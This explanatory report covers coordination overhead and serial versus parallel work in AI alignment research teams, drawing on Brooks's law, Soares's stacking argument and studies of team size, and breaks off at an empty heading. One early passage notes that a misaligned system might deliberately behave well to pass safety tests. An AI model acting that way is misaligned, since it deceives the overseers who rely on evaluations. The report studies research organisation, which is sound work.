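# Coordination overhead as alignment research teams grow

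## What does it cost to add a person to a research team?

Coordination overhead is the time a team spends keeping its members' work consistent, rather than doing the work. It includes explaining a project to a new colleague, meeting to decide what to try next, reviewing someone else's results and waiting for decisions. A person working alone has no coordination overhead, but the amount per person usually rises as a team grows, so doubling a team may fall far short of doubling its output.

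By the late 1960s, managers of large programming projects were writing about how teams lose time as they grow. Teams that work on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend, now face the same problem. Some of these teams have grown quickly, and their members have described what that was like, but almost nobody has measured the effects. The standard explanation therefore still comes from software, where it rests on managers' experience, a modest amount of project data and some simple models.

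### What alignment teams do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says alignment "remains an open scientific problem". It describes work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and on scalable oversight, in which some AI systems supervise others. Other researchers look for training methods that keep a system responsive to human control.

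Unlike most engineering, alignment research has no direct test of success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that a misaligned system might deliberately behave well in order to pass. Researchers therefore study stand-ins. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives as examples honesty evaluations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so that they can study it. Someone must then judge how much can be inferred from the result about the alignment of the system that matters. Two competent people can disagree about that after looking at the same experiment, and settling the disagreement is part of the research, so not all coordination is waste.

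Engineering toward a known goal differs from exploratory research, in which the question, the method or both are still unsettled. A group that has to make a training run twice as fast can write down what counts as finished before it starts. But a group studying whether a model plans ahead may find after two months that "planning" was the wrong word for what the model does, and that half its measurements relate to a question it has since dropped.

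Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that he sees his team's job as exploring how to understand what happens inside these "mysterious black boxes". His *My Research Process* splits a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. During exploration, researchers aim only to gain information about the problem. They gather evidence for particular hypotheses in the understanding stage. Nanda tells researchers to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, but warns that people who switch constantly learn nothing.

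Most alignment teams do both kinds of work, often in the same week, because they usually need some ordinary software before they can try to answer an exploratory question.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, in 1964 and 1965. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took roughly 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. Brooks tried to explain why in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which contains what is now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

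In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks calls the man-month a myth because it measures cost but not progress. Cost is the number of people multiplied by the number of months. Progress is proportional to that product only when people can divide the work and do it without talking to each other, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. Brooks gives three reasons why systems programming is nothing like this.

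Some tasks cannot be divided at all. If each step has to wait for the one before, extra people change nothing, and Brooks's illustration is that bearing a child takes nine months however many women one assigns to the job. He thought much of software had this character because debugging is sequential. (How much of alignment research is serial work of this kind is a matter of dispute.)

New members also go through a ramp-up period, when they produce little and take up colleagues' time. Each has to learn the technology, the project's goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Newcomers can't divide this learning among themselves, so the total effort it requires rises in proportion to their number.

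Communication effort grows faster than the team. If each part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, the effort rises as n(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of workers. This is the number of pairs, since each worker has n − 1 colleagues and halving n(n − 1) avoids counting every pair twice. Two people have one link, three have three, four have six and ten have 45. The formula leaves out the extra effort needed when three or four people must settle something jointly.

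In an example from Brooks, three programmers have a job estimated at 12 person-months, with a milestone at the end of each of four months. They reach the first milestone a month late. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, which calls for four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the three veterans spends the third month training them. The other two veterans complete two person-months of work, leaving seven, plus the extra work of re-dividing a three-person job among five people and testing the result for longer. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

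Training alone does not support that conclusion. Five people need 1.4 months to do seven person-months of work, so if training were the only added work, they would finish after about 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five. The two new people fail to help only if repartitioning and extra testing take about three more person-months. Brooks says this additional work is substantial but never estimates it. When he restated his argument 20 years later, in the book's anniversary edition (1995), he listed repartitioning, training and communication as the three ways in which added people increase the total effort.

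Brooks's extract in the computing magazine *Datamation* (1974) reports a little data from Joel Aron of IBM, who studied nine large systems and sorted them by how much the programmers and the parts of the system interacted. Productivity was about 10,000 instructions per person-year with very few interactions, 5,000 with some and 1,500 with many. This nearly sevenfold spread is in the direction Brooks would predict, but it is not clean evidence about coordination, because systems with many interacting parts are also harder to write. Brooks looked at similar figures from Bell Labs and wondered whether the hard programs had needed more people or had become bigger jobs because more people were on them.

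Melvin Conway made a related complaint several years earlier in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), where he noted that ordinary accounting treats two people working for a year and a hundred people working for a week as equal in value. He counted communication paths too (about half the square of the headcount), and concluded that even a moderately small organisation must restrict communication so that people can get some work done. His main thesis, now called Conway's law, was that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure, so these restrictions also shape the product. If two groups seldom talk, the parts they build will tend to fit together only at the points they discussed.

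### An example with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows how coordination overhead adds up. Suppose each pair of team members has a link that takes up 5% of each person's working time. A team of n people then loses the equivalent of 0.05n(n − 1) full-time researchers to coordination, leaving a useful output of n − 0.05n(n − 1) full-time researchers.

| People | Links | Lost to links | Useful output | Output per person |
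|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 28 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 105 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.30 |

Output per person falls from the first person added. Total output peaks at ten or eleven people, and a team of fifteen gets less done than a team of eight.

The eleventh hire spends half the week coordinating with ten colleagues and the other half on research, and so looks like a contributor. But each of those colleagues also loses 5% of a week to coordinating with the new hire, which adds up to half a researcher's week, so the net gain is zero. The team might not notice, because the loss is spread so thinly that nobody has much reason to complain.

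Where the peak falls means little, because it depends entirely on the 5%. At 2% per link the peak moves to about 25 people, and at 1% to about 50. Real figures for time lost are hard to compare with the table. Charles Portman, a software manager at the British computer maker ICL, asked his teams to keep daily logs, and Brooks reports that they spent only half the working week on programming and debugging. Some of the rest went to meetings and paperwork, but some also went to sickness, broken machines and unrelated jobs.

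If the team of five is eight weeks from a deadline and adds no one, it delivers 4.0 × 8 = 32 person-weeks of useful work. Suppose instead that three people join at once, and that for the first four weeks each of them produces nothing and takes half of one colleague's time. The original five now have seven links each, which take up 35% of their week and leave 3.25 researchers' worth of time between them. Training takes another 1.5, leaving 1.75, or seven person-weeks over the first four weeks. In the second four weeks, the full team of eight works at its rate of 5.2 and adds 20.8 person-weeks.

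By its deadline, the team has done 27.8 person-weeks of work instead of 32, about 13% less than if it had hired nobody. It breaks even after about eleven and a half weeks, so the hires increase total output only if the work is due later than that. After that point, the team gains 1.2 person-weeks on the original five every week, and over a full year it would produce roughly 23% more than they would, with 60% more people.

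The calculation counts the time veterans spend on links with the newcomers separately from the time they spend training them, which is arguably double counting. If the training time already covers those links, the team delivers 30.8 person-weeks by the deadline and breaks even after nine weeks, which weakens the result but doesn't reverse it.

Removing the communication links altogether does reverse the result. With ramp-up as the only overhead, five people would produce 40 person-weeks of work in the eight weeks, and the enlarged team would produce 46. So in this example, a month of ramp-up makes the project later only when combined with the permanent overhead of communication.

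Ramp-up recurs, however, even in a team that has stopped growing. Brooks cites an estimate by Fernando Corbató of MIT that a long project should expect to lose 20% of its people every year and train their replacements. Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Labs estimated that a large project can sustain at most 30% growth a year, because faster growth strains the informal structure through which people communicate. At both rates, a team of ten would have five newcomers to train in a year. These are experienced managers' rules of thumb for large software projects, given without supporting data. Still, going from five people to eight in one step is 60% growth, twice Vyssotsky's ceiling.

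### How far Brooks himself believed it

Brooks introduced his law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", and he never argued that teams should simply stay small. Large projects need many people, even if adding them is inefficient. He considered how a small team would have handled OS/360, which took 5,000 person-years of work. If ten programmers were each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and the team gained another factor of seven from needing so little communication, the work would take them ten years, and Brooks doubted that anyone would still want the result.

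By 1995 other researchers had tested the law with their own models. Brooks thought the best was Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick's 1991 simulation of a medium-sized software project in which newcomers had a learning curve. They found that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always delay it further. Timing matters a good deal because newcomers set the project back at first and need weeks to make up the loss. Similarly, the three hires in the invented example do harm when they join eight weeks before the deadline but would have helped at sixteen weeks.

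Richard Stutzke built a simpler model in 1994 and compared it with a real project that had slipped halfway through, doubled its staff and still met its original schedule. This one case shows that Brooks's law has exceptions. Stutzke left communication out of his model because he regarded it as a second-order effect. For a growing team, most depends on whether he was right. If he was, the overhead of a new member is mainly ramp-up and fades with time, but if communication between members dominates, the overhead lasts as long as the team does.

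Brooks objected that neither model counted the work of repartitioning, which he had often found to be considerable. He still considered his law "the best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", a first guess meant to stop managers from reflexively hiring when a project falls behind.

Brooks's formula of n(n − 1)/2 communication links applies only if everyone must talk to everyone, and many projects do not meet that condition. Effectiviology's article *Brooks' Law* quotes a 2009 paper by Capiluppi and Adams on KDE, a free software project whose code is highly modular. They found that 300 developers needed only as much communication as the first ten had. They also concluded that the law still held among the core developers, which suggests that a project can spare most of its members the extra communication, but not the people who keep the whole project consistent. Dividing a research team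 can have a similar effect, though it has drawbacks.

### Why exploratory work may cost more

Brooks was writing about software projects whose exploratory work was already done. His rule of thumb gives a third of the schedule to planning, which is more than was usual. He says even this is barely enough to produce a solid specification and not enough for "research or exploration of totally new techniques". An exploratory team spends much of its time on the work his schedule leaves out. The discussion below extends his reasoning from software to research, an inference nobody has tested on alignment teams.

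Brooks says a newcomer must learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work. The technology changes fairly slowly even in a research group, but an unexpected result can change the other three in an afternoon. Someone who joined three weeks ago then has to learn the plan again from colleagues who are still working it out. There may be no document to read, because a direction the team might drop next month is hardly worth a written specification. If this stretches ramp-up from four weeks to eight in the invented example, the break-even point moves from 11.5 weeks to 23.

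The links between people also change. In an engineering project with a stable design, people learn whom they need to talk to and can stop talking to the rest. Conway pointed out that the need to communicate depends on the current design concept, and that the first concept is almost never the best one available. When the concept changes, so does the list of people who need to talk, and everyone has to be told. A team that revises its main hypothesis every few weeks goes through this repeatedly, while a team building to a specification may go through it once or twice.

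However, the model leaves out the best reason to hire a researcher: new ideas. It counts newcomers only as extra hours. In exploratory work, one good idea can be worth more than all the hours in the example, and a newcomer who sees that a line of work is hopeless may save the team months of effort. Brooks singled out one of Stutzke's conditions for people who join a software project late, which is that they should work within the existing process and not try to improve it. That is sensible advice a few weeks before a delivery date, but a research team that followed it would spend the full ramp-up time on a newcomer and then ask them not to question the plan.

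## How much of alignment research can be done in parallel?

Even if a team spent no time coordinating or bringing new people up to speed, adding people might not produce an answer any sooner. Some of the work may be serial, as Brooks thought debugging was, and extra people can't speed up steps that must be done one after another.

Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, separates two limits on parallel research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. One is the difficulty of coordinating researchers. The other is the "serial depth" of AI experiments, which arises because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More computers let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make any single one finish earlier. Trammell illustrates serial depth with a robot factory whose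 productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

Trammell also says researchers have barely studied how far research can be parallelised. For alignment, the evidence consists of arguments, historical analogies and a little testimony. All the numbers below are either invented for illustration or estimated from experience.

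### Why Soares thinks researchers don't stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says researchers "stack" if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. He reported on the online forum LessWrong that he had tried a few ways to get several people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

He doesn't think the field is doing anything particularly wrong. In his account, the space of possible approaches is enormous, most people can't make progress in it without an intuition to guide them, and few have intuitions that point towards a plausible solution. When the field does find such a person, their intuition is likely to point somewhere new, so they start a separate line of work and the existing ones go no faster.

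He adds what he calls a "crappy toy model", in which every such person has a vision that would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along their own path. The field then finishes 30 years after the first visionary began, however many others join later.

The toy model assumes more than the testimony supports. Soares observed that strong researchers did not combine their efforts. That could happen even if the work were perfectly divisible, because they might disagree about what the work is. The 30 years are fixed only if it is also impossible for one person to shorten another's path by helping.

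### A thousand person-years

Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that some alignment work cannot be divided among researchers. He was responding to researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities on the grounds that their work helps alignment even more, rather than writing about team size. He said they were using up time, which the field could not replace by adding people.

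In his example, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year chunks. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and nothing can speed them up.

Four people can take one long chunk each and finish in 25 years. The remaining 900 person-years make 180 short chunks. One person can do five of these in 25 years, so 36 people can do them all in that time, bringing the total to 40 people. A forty-first person could take over some short chunks and let a colleague finish early, but the long chunks would still take 25 years.

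| People | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 4 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 41 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

A team of n people needs 1,000/n years or 25 years, whichever is longer, apart from some rounding because the short chunks don't always divide evenly.

In this example, researchers stack perfectly up to 40 people. Growing the team from ten to forty cuts the time to a quarter, which fits Soares's definition of stacking. The example describes a field in which researchers stack very well until they reach a fixed minimum time, so it doesn't illustrate his claim that researchers don't stack. One could accept that such a minimum exists and reject his claim about stacking, or the reverse.

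Soares applies the example to a world in which AGI is 26 years away, which leaves the field one year to spare. If research brings AGI two years closer, the field runs out of time, even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. He gives the same answer to people who expect many talented researchers to join the field once dangerous systems are close. A thousand researchers working for five years would supply 5,000 person-years, five times what the example needs, but would not finish any of the four long chunks.

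The minimum time depends on the length of the longest chunk, not on the 90/10 split that gets most of the attention. If the 100 serial person-years formed ten chunks of ten years, 100 people could finish in ten years. If those 100 person-years formed a single chain, the minimum would be 100 years, and an eleventh person wouldn't shorten that. The split is the same in all three versions, so applying the argument to a real research programme requires knowing how long its longest chain is, not just what share of the work is serial.

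Soares didn't estimate the 25 years from data. He says his real model is more complicated, and that 25 years feels fast to him. He describes two ways such a long delay could arise. In one, a single researcher withdraws for years to rework the basic concepts, as Soares thinks Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry. In the other, a field forms around slightly wrong concepts, trains a new generation in them, and waits for someone from that generation to see past them. A field that has to do this three times is unlikely to finish in five years.

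These stories have different implications for hiring. A lone thinker's pace depends on that person, and colleagues may only distract them. A generational change needs new students, and training many of them might well raise the chance that one sees what is wrong. But students take years to train, so the change would still take some minimum time.

### Searching in many directions at once

Several readers of the stacking argument accepted that researchers don't stack but doubted that this matters much. One suggested that most current directions lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which ones without trying them. In that case, each additional researcher raises the chance that somebody is working on a good direction, even if none of them help each other. If every direction had an independent 2% chance of success (an invented figure), ten directions would give an 18% chance that at least one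 works, and a hundred would give 87%.

Another reader thought that many new visions have a decent chance of paying off in less than 30 years. If every direction eventually works but takes between 10 and 50 years, with all lengths equally likely, a field with one direction waits 30 years on average. With 3 directions, the average wait for the fastest falls to 20 years, with 9 to 14, and with 39 to 11. The average never falls below 10 years, and the last 30 directions together save only 3. A third commenter also conceded that, although parallel bets help, Soares is still right that the field can't do without some minimum amount of time if every bet needs it.

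All of this depends on newcomers going in new directions, and some testimony suggests they don't. In a separate online debate, when about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, one participant saw a boom in research groups but almost no new agendas, and thought nearly all the existing ones were at least five years old. One of Soares's readers said most people they talk to believe they must fit into someone else's idea of safety research to get paid. Ten people who join the same agenda add at most one direction to the search. These observations are compatible with Soares's if the few people able to lead research go their own way, as he says, while most other newcomers join existing agendas.

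One commenter opposed spreading the field out, arguing that with AGI close, researchers should strengthen existing approaches and persuade AI companies to use them, because any rigorous approach would improve the odds somewhat. On this view, the benefits of different approaches add up even if the researchers who developed them won't work together.

### Habits, and the wrong baseline

Another commenter agreed that the nature of the problem was the main reason researchers fail to stack, but also blamed the culture of LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. People there enjoy reinventing ideas in their own terms, and readers upvote them for it, while academic journals tend to reject work that doesn't build on earlier work. The commenter thought the community could have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner if it had built on the work of the neuroscientist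 Karl Friston and others.

Nobody can check that estimate, but the general claim is testable. If it is true, people's work should add up better in groups that require them to build on earlier results than in groups that don't. But if Soares is right that fields often grow up around subtly wrong concepts, that requirement might also keep fields relying on those concepts for longer.

A further objection was that Soares used the wrong baseline. No one expects a million people to build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people could, or one person to build it a thousand times more slowly. Adding people to any complex project takes skilled management, and good researchers are not usually good managers too. The commenter argued that a few failed attempts to combine researchers' efforts should therefore be expected, and are weak evidence about alignment in particular.

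This objection weakens Soares's evidence that alignment is unusual, because his testimony doesn't compare it with other difficult research. His definition of stacking is also strict. Four times as many people finishing in half the time would fail it, though many research managers would welcome that result. But the practical conclusion still holds, because a manager whose researchers don't stack has the same problem whether or not managers in other fields share it.

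In *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a LessWrong discussion that began from Soares's argument, Nathan Helm-Burger estimates from his own experience that roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would see a new problem the same way, get on well and make each other more productive. He is therefore not surprised that about ten new alignment researchers had produced no such match.

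If those odds apply to each pair, a larger field should contain more matches. Ten people form 45 pairs, which gives between a 4% and a 20% chance of at least one match. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs and should contain between one and six matches. The same growth in pairs that adds communication overhead inside a team adds chances of a match across the field. People would still have to find their match, but they don't all need to be in the same team to do so.

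### Which work divides

Soares's rule of thumb is that work close to observing how current systems behave divides well among researchers, while work that needs a good theoretical framework doesn't. His clearest example of divisible work is many people studying one artificial mind with good tools for seeing inside it, though he doubts the field will get that far.

Evaluations can be done in parallel. A team that wants to know whether a model lies under pressure can write 500 test scenarios, give 50 to each of ten people and pool the results. Groups can also train different model organisms without waiting for each other. People can build the parts of a tool separately too, once they have agreed what each part must do.

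But even an evaluation has steps that can't be split among people. Somebody has to decide what counts as a lie before anyone writes a scenario, and somebody has to interpret the results. If the definition takes two months, the scenarios take ten person-months and the interpretation takes one month, then one person needs 13 months, ten people need four, and a hundred need 3.1. The project can't take less than three months, even though more than three-quarters of the work divides perfectly. A larger team could run more such projects at once, which is very useful if the projects don't depend on each other.

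Interpretability research is partly serial and partly parallel. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that finding a good way to interpret transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, may be serial, since each method builds on what earlier ones revealed. Once a method works, many people can apply it to different parts of a model.

Another commenter in the thread noted that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering can absorb many more people, as wartime technology programmes showed. Someone replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem. Once someone has invented a framework, many engineers can work on it in parallel.

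That answer changes the totals in the original example, where the divisible work runs alongside the serial work. If the divisible work can't start until the four long chunks are finished, 40 people take 50 years, because they spend a second 25 years on the short chunks. With 180 people the total is 30 years. Hiring beyond 40 therefore helps a great deal, but only after year 25. Until then, all but four of the researchers have nothing useful to do. A field in that position should prioritize its ability to grow later over its present size.

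Another commenter objected that giving priority to serial work assumes someone can tell in advance which work is serial and who should do it. Researchers may only learn that from the results of a lot of parallel work, including work that fails.

### Making the serial part shorter

The forty-first person can still save time if they can speed up the four people on the long chunks. In an answer to *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Brendan Long suggested relieving the theorist of every unnecessary task, including cooking and mowing the lawn, and supplying experts to answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. If theorists spend 60% of their working time on the problem and an assistant raises that to 80%, a 25-year chunk shrinks to just under 19 years. This assumes that the theorist is short of hours. Freeing up time would make little difference if the ideas need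 years to mature.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), MIRI's co-founder, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that safety work depends more on insight than other AI work does and so is harder to divide among people. On this view, slower economic growth would help by leaving more time. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* replies that growth makes each person more productive, so a researcher gets through more steps in a career before a successor has to start from scratch. Serial work needs a certain number of steps, but the calendar time it takes depends on how fast people complete them.

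Institutions such as peer review can also make naturally serial work more parallel, according to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who credited them with letting mathematicians explore new areas quickly. In Trammell's factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would similarly let engineers test many changes at once. In both cases, the share of work that must be done serially depends partly on the available tools, so a team may gain more by building better tools than by hiring.

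### What would show the proportions are wrong

A record of past conceptual advances in alignment, listing which depended on which, how long each took and how many people worked on it, would be a first step toward testing Soares's claim. If groups produced the important concepts within months, a 25-year chunk would look far too long. If the concepts came from individuals after years of work, and adding people to the same question made no difference, his claim would have better support than it has now. Nobody appears to have compiled such a record, and researchers would disagree about which advances to include.

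Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work. This would measure something people now only guess at. But both sides already expect well-defined problems to divide well, so the result would reveal little about how well the search for concepts divides.

The proportions would also be wrong if alignment doesn't need the serial theory. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* suggested that an imperfect "craft" of alignment might be good enough for systems up to a certain level, and that those systems could then help researchers align the next ones. The long chunks of serial work would then be unnecessary, provided the craft stayed ahead of the systems. Much of the disagreement about parallel work is over whether safety requires a new theory of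 minds, which would take a long chain of dependent steps, or only gradual improvements, which could be split into many smaller tasks.

Soares does not appear to have published new proportions since 2022. In MIRI's work, time is still the scarce resource. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, draws on MIRI's research to propose a treaty halting AI development, partly to allow time for safe methods. The opposite view predates Soares's example. According to an answer in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the idea that safety work is harder to do in parallel than other AI work.

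More researchers now seem to expect that they can iterate. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, saying that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". In the same article, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from it. If they are right, the field doesn't need to finish a 25-year theory before the first dangerous system arrives. But iteration also has serial steps, because researchers can't learn from a model's failures until the model exists. A larger team can study each model more thoroughly, but it won't get the next lesson sooner.

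## Do larger teams produce less per person, or less that is new?

Researchers have used detailed records from software and academic science teams to measure how much each person produces in teams of different sizes, and how often those teams change the direction of a field. None of these studies covers an alignment team.

The oldest finding dates from 1913, when the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that each person in a group produces less as the group grows. Coordination overhead is one possible cause of this Ringelmann effect. Another is that people try less hard when others share the work, which better coordination wouldn't fix.

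### Open-source software gives two opposite answers

Open-source projects are convenient to study because anyone can see who changed which file and when. Developers submit their changes in batches called commits, which researchers can count.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) analysed 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It compared the number of commits in each five-day window with the number of developers active in that window. Commits grew roughly as the number of active developers to the power 4/3. Doubling the active developers therefore multiplied commits by about 2.5, so each developer made roughly a quarter more. The gains were smaller in large groups.

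Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer then found the opposite in 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) explains how the two studies differ. Scholtes's group counted everyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured each member's weekly output. Commits per member scaled with team size to the power −0.75, so doubling the team cut each member's commits by about 40% and raised the total by only 19%.

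Much of the gap depends on who counts as a member. A volunteer who corrects one typo in January stays on Scholtes's team list until late October, adding to the headcount but producing nothing more. When his group divided each week's commits by the number of people active that week, the exponent was only −0.24, meaning that commits per person fell 15% with each doubling of team size. Sornette's approach can err in the other direction, making larger teams look more productive than they are. If volunteers turn up when there is a lot to do, such as before a release, busy weeks will have more people and more commits from each of them, even if nobody makes anybody else more productive.

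Maillart and Sornette replied that averages mislead in projects where a few people do most of the work. A larger group is more likely to include one of these people, and that alone could make output grow faster than headcount. Sornette and colleagues had offered another explanation, in which one person's commit prompts others to fix or extend it. They did not try to separate the two, but the difference matters when hiring researchers. If rare individuals account for the gain, a large team is mainly a way of finding them, and they could work just as well apart. Rare individuals can't fully explain the gain in the Apache web server project, one of the study's main examples. The spread of commits among Apache's developers implies that output grows as team size raised to the power of about 1.09, but the measured exponent was 1.5.

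Both groups suspected they disagreed because they had chosen different projects. Most of the projects Sornette's group studied had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes's group had deliberately picked larger ones. Gut and Goldman tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) by applying each group's method to the other's projects. The table shows the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

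| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, keeping all slopes | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Each original method gave mostly the same answer on both sets of projects, so the choice of projects explains only a small part of the disagreement. Gut and Goldman traced more of it to how the calculations were done. Sornette's group appears to have dropped every period in which the relationship was not statistically significant, which removes slopes near zero and so raises the average. Scholtes's group included the first months of each project, when a few developers may upload code they wrote earlier and so look very productive. Correcting both problems reduces the disagreement, but output still grows faster than team size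 in 85% of all the projects by one method and only 37% by the other.

In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues tried to choose projects more carefully. Their group includes all three researchers who wrote the 58-project study. They started with more than 125 million GitHub repositories and discarded copies, inactive projects and anything that wasn't collaborative software. From the rest they sampled 201 projects across ten size bands, with teams of two to 1,711 people. They also removed the largest and smallest 2.5% of commits to limit the effect of uploaded code, although Gut and Goldman found that a filter like this doesn't fully solve the problem of the early months.

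In this sample, teams twice as large produced 22% to 30% less per member, depending on the measure of output, and so 40% to 56% more in total. Total output kept rising at every team size, whereas in the link-count model, which uses invented numbers, it peaks and then falls.

Those percentages assume no change in how many colleagues' code each person edits or in the share of editing done on other people's code. Without these two factors, team size explained less than 15% of the variation, and small teams of similar size differed in output per member by a factor of up to 10,000. Adding the two factors raised the explained share to nearly half. Teams whose members did more of their editing on other people's code produced much less per member. This looks like coordination overhead within a single task, since people have to understand a colleague's code before changing it.

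Gote and colleagues also looked for an ideal team size. Two of their eight output measures suggested one, 7 people on one measure and 19 on the other, but both peaks disappeared when they accounted for the two collaboration features. Very small teams may still be an exception to the general decline. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than headcount, though the effect weakened beyond ten people.

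The software that researchers use to extract these records can also affect the answer. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies of software development with four extraction tools. Two of the conclusions held with every tool, but the third could change depending on the tool.

Most alignment researchers are employees, who don't drift in and out of projects as volunteers do, so company data may be a better guide. Gut and Goldman cite an analysis of industrial software projects by Lavazza and colleagues, who in most cases found neither economies nor diseconomies of scale. Gut and Goldman also cite two reviews of the wider literature, covering 121 and 99 publications, which found that larger teams are slightly or moderately less productive. A moderate loss per person is the most plausible reading of the software evidence, but its size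 is uncertain.

### Scientists and volunteers

Code is an imperfect measure of research output, because abandoning a bad hypothesis may be worth more than writing a thousand lines. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) instead examined whether 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation had produced results such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Coordination activities predicted these outcomes, especially dividing responsibility for tasks and sharing knowledge between investigators.

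Their earlier study of 62 collaborations, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, compared the obstacles to working across universities and across disciplines. Projects with lead investigators at more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those that spanned fewer. Bringing distant researchers together in person only slightly reduced the problems of working across universities.

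Both studies are about institutions rather than headcount, so they apply most directly to alignment projects that several organisations share. They also suggest that cutting coordination can make results worse. Time spent dividing up a project counts as overhead in this report, but the projects that did more of this tended to get better results.

In all these studies, large and small teams may differ in ways other than size, such as how difficult or popular their projects are. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) instead reports an experiment in which 47 online teams of 1 to 32 people did crisis mapping, which means turning reports from a disaster into a map of events. People in teams made less effort than people who worked alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the task, but they collaborated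 more as the teams grew.

The lower effort per person is consistent with Ringelmann's finding, but it doesn't show that a team gets less done than the same number of people working separately, because collaboration can make up for the lost effort. Crisis mapping also has a clear goal from the start, so it resembles a well-defined evaluation project more than exploratory work.

*Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) covers about 1.5 million publications that responded to societal crises. Papers with more authors had more measured impact, but with diminishing returns. A logarithmic curve fitted the data best, so each doubling of the author team added about the same amount, and going from 50 authors to 100 added only about as much as going from two to four. The returns diminished at different rates in different crises.

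### How the disruption index works

A large team could produce less per person and still be worth its cost if it made discoveries that small teams don't. Citation counts can't show this, because a paper that refines a known result may get as many citations as one that starts a new field. The disruption index is an attempt to separate the two. It measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or together with them. For a paper F, the formula is:

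(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite F but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both F and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not F. The index runs from −1 to +1. Researchers call a paper with a high score disruptive, because later authors cite it without citing the work before it, and a paper with a negative score developmental, because later authors treat it as part of an existing line of work.

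Suppose paper F cites one earlier paper. Ten later papers cite F, of which four also cite the earlier paper and six do not. Another ten cite only the earlier paper. The index is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4 + 10) = 0.10, so F is slightly disruptive.

Now suppose F had cited one more relevant work. Two of the six papers that cited F alone also cite this second reference, and another ten papers cite it but neither F nor the first reference. N_F falls from six to four, N_B rises from four to six and N_R rises from 10 to 20, so the index is now (4 − 6)/30 = −0.07. F contains the same ideas, and later authors have used it in the same way, but its score has changed from disruptive to developmental.

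### The case for small teams

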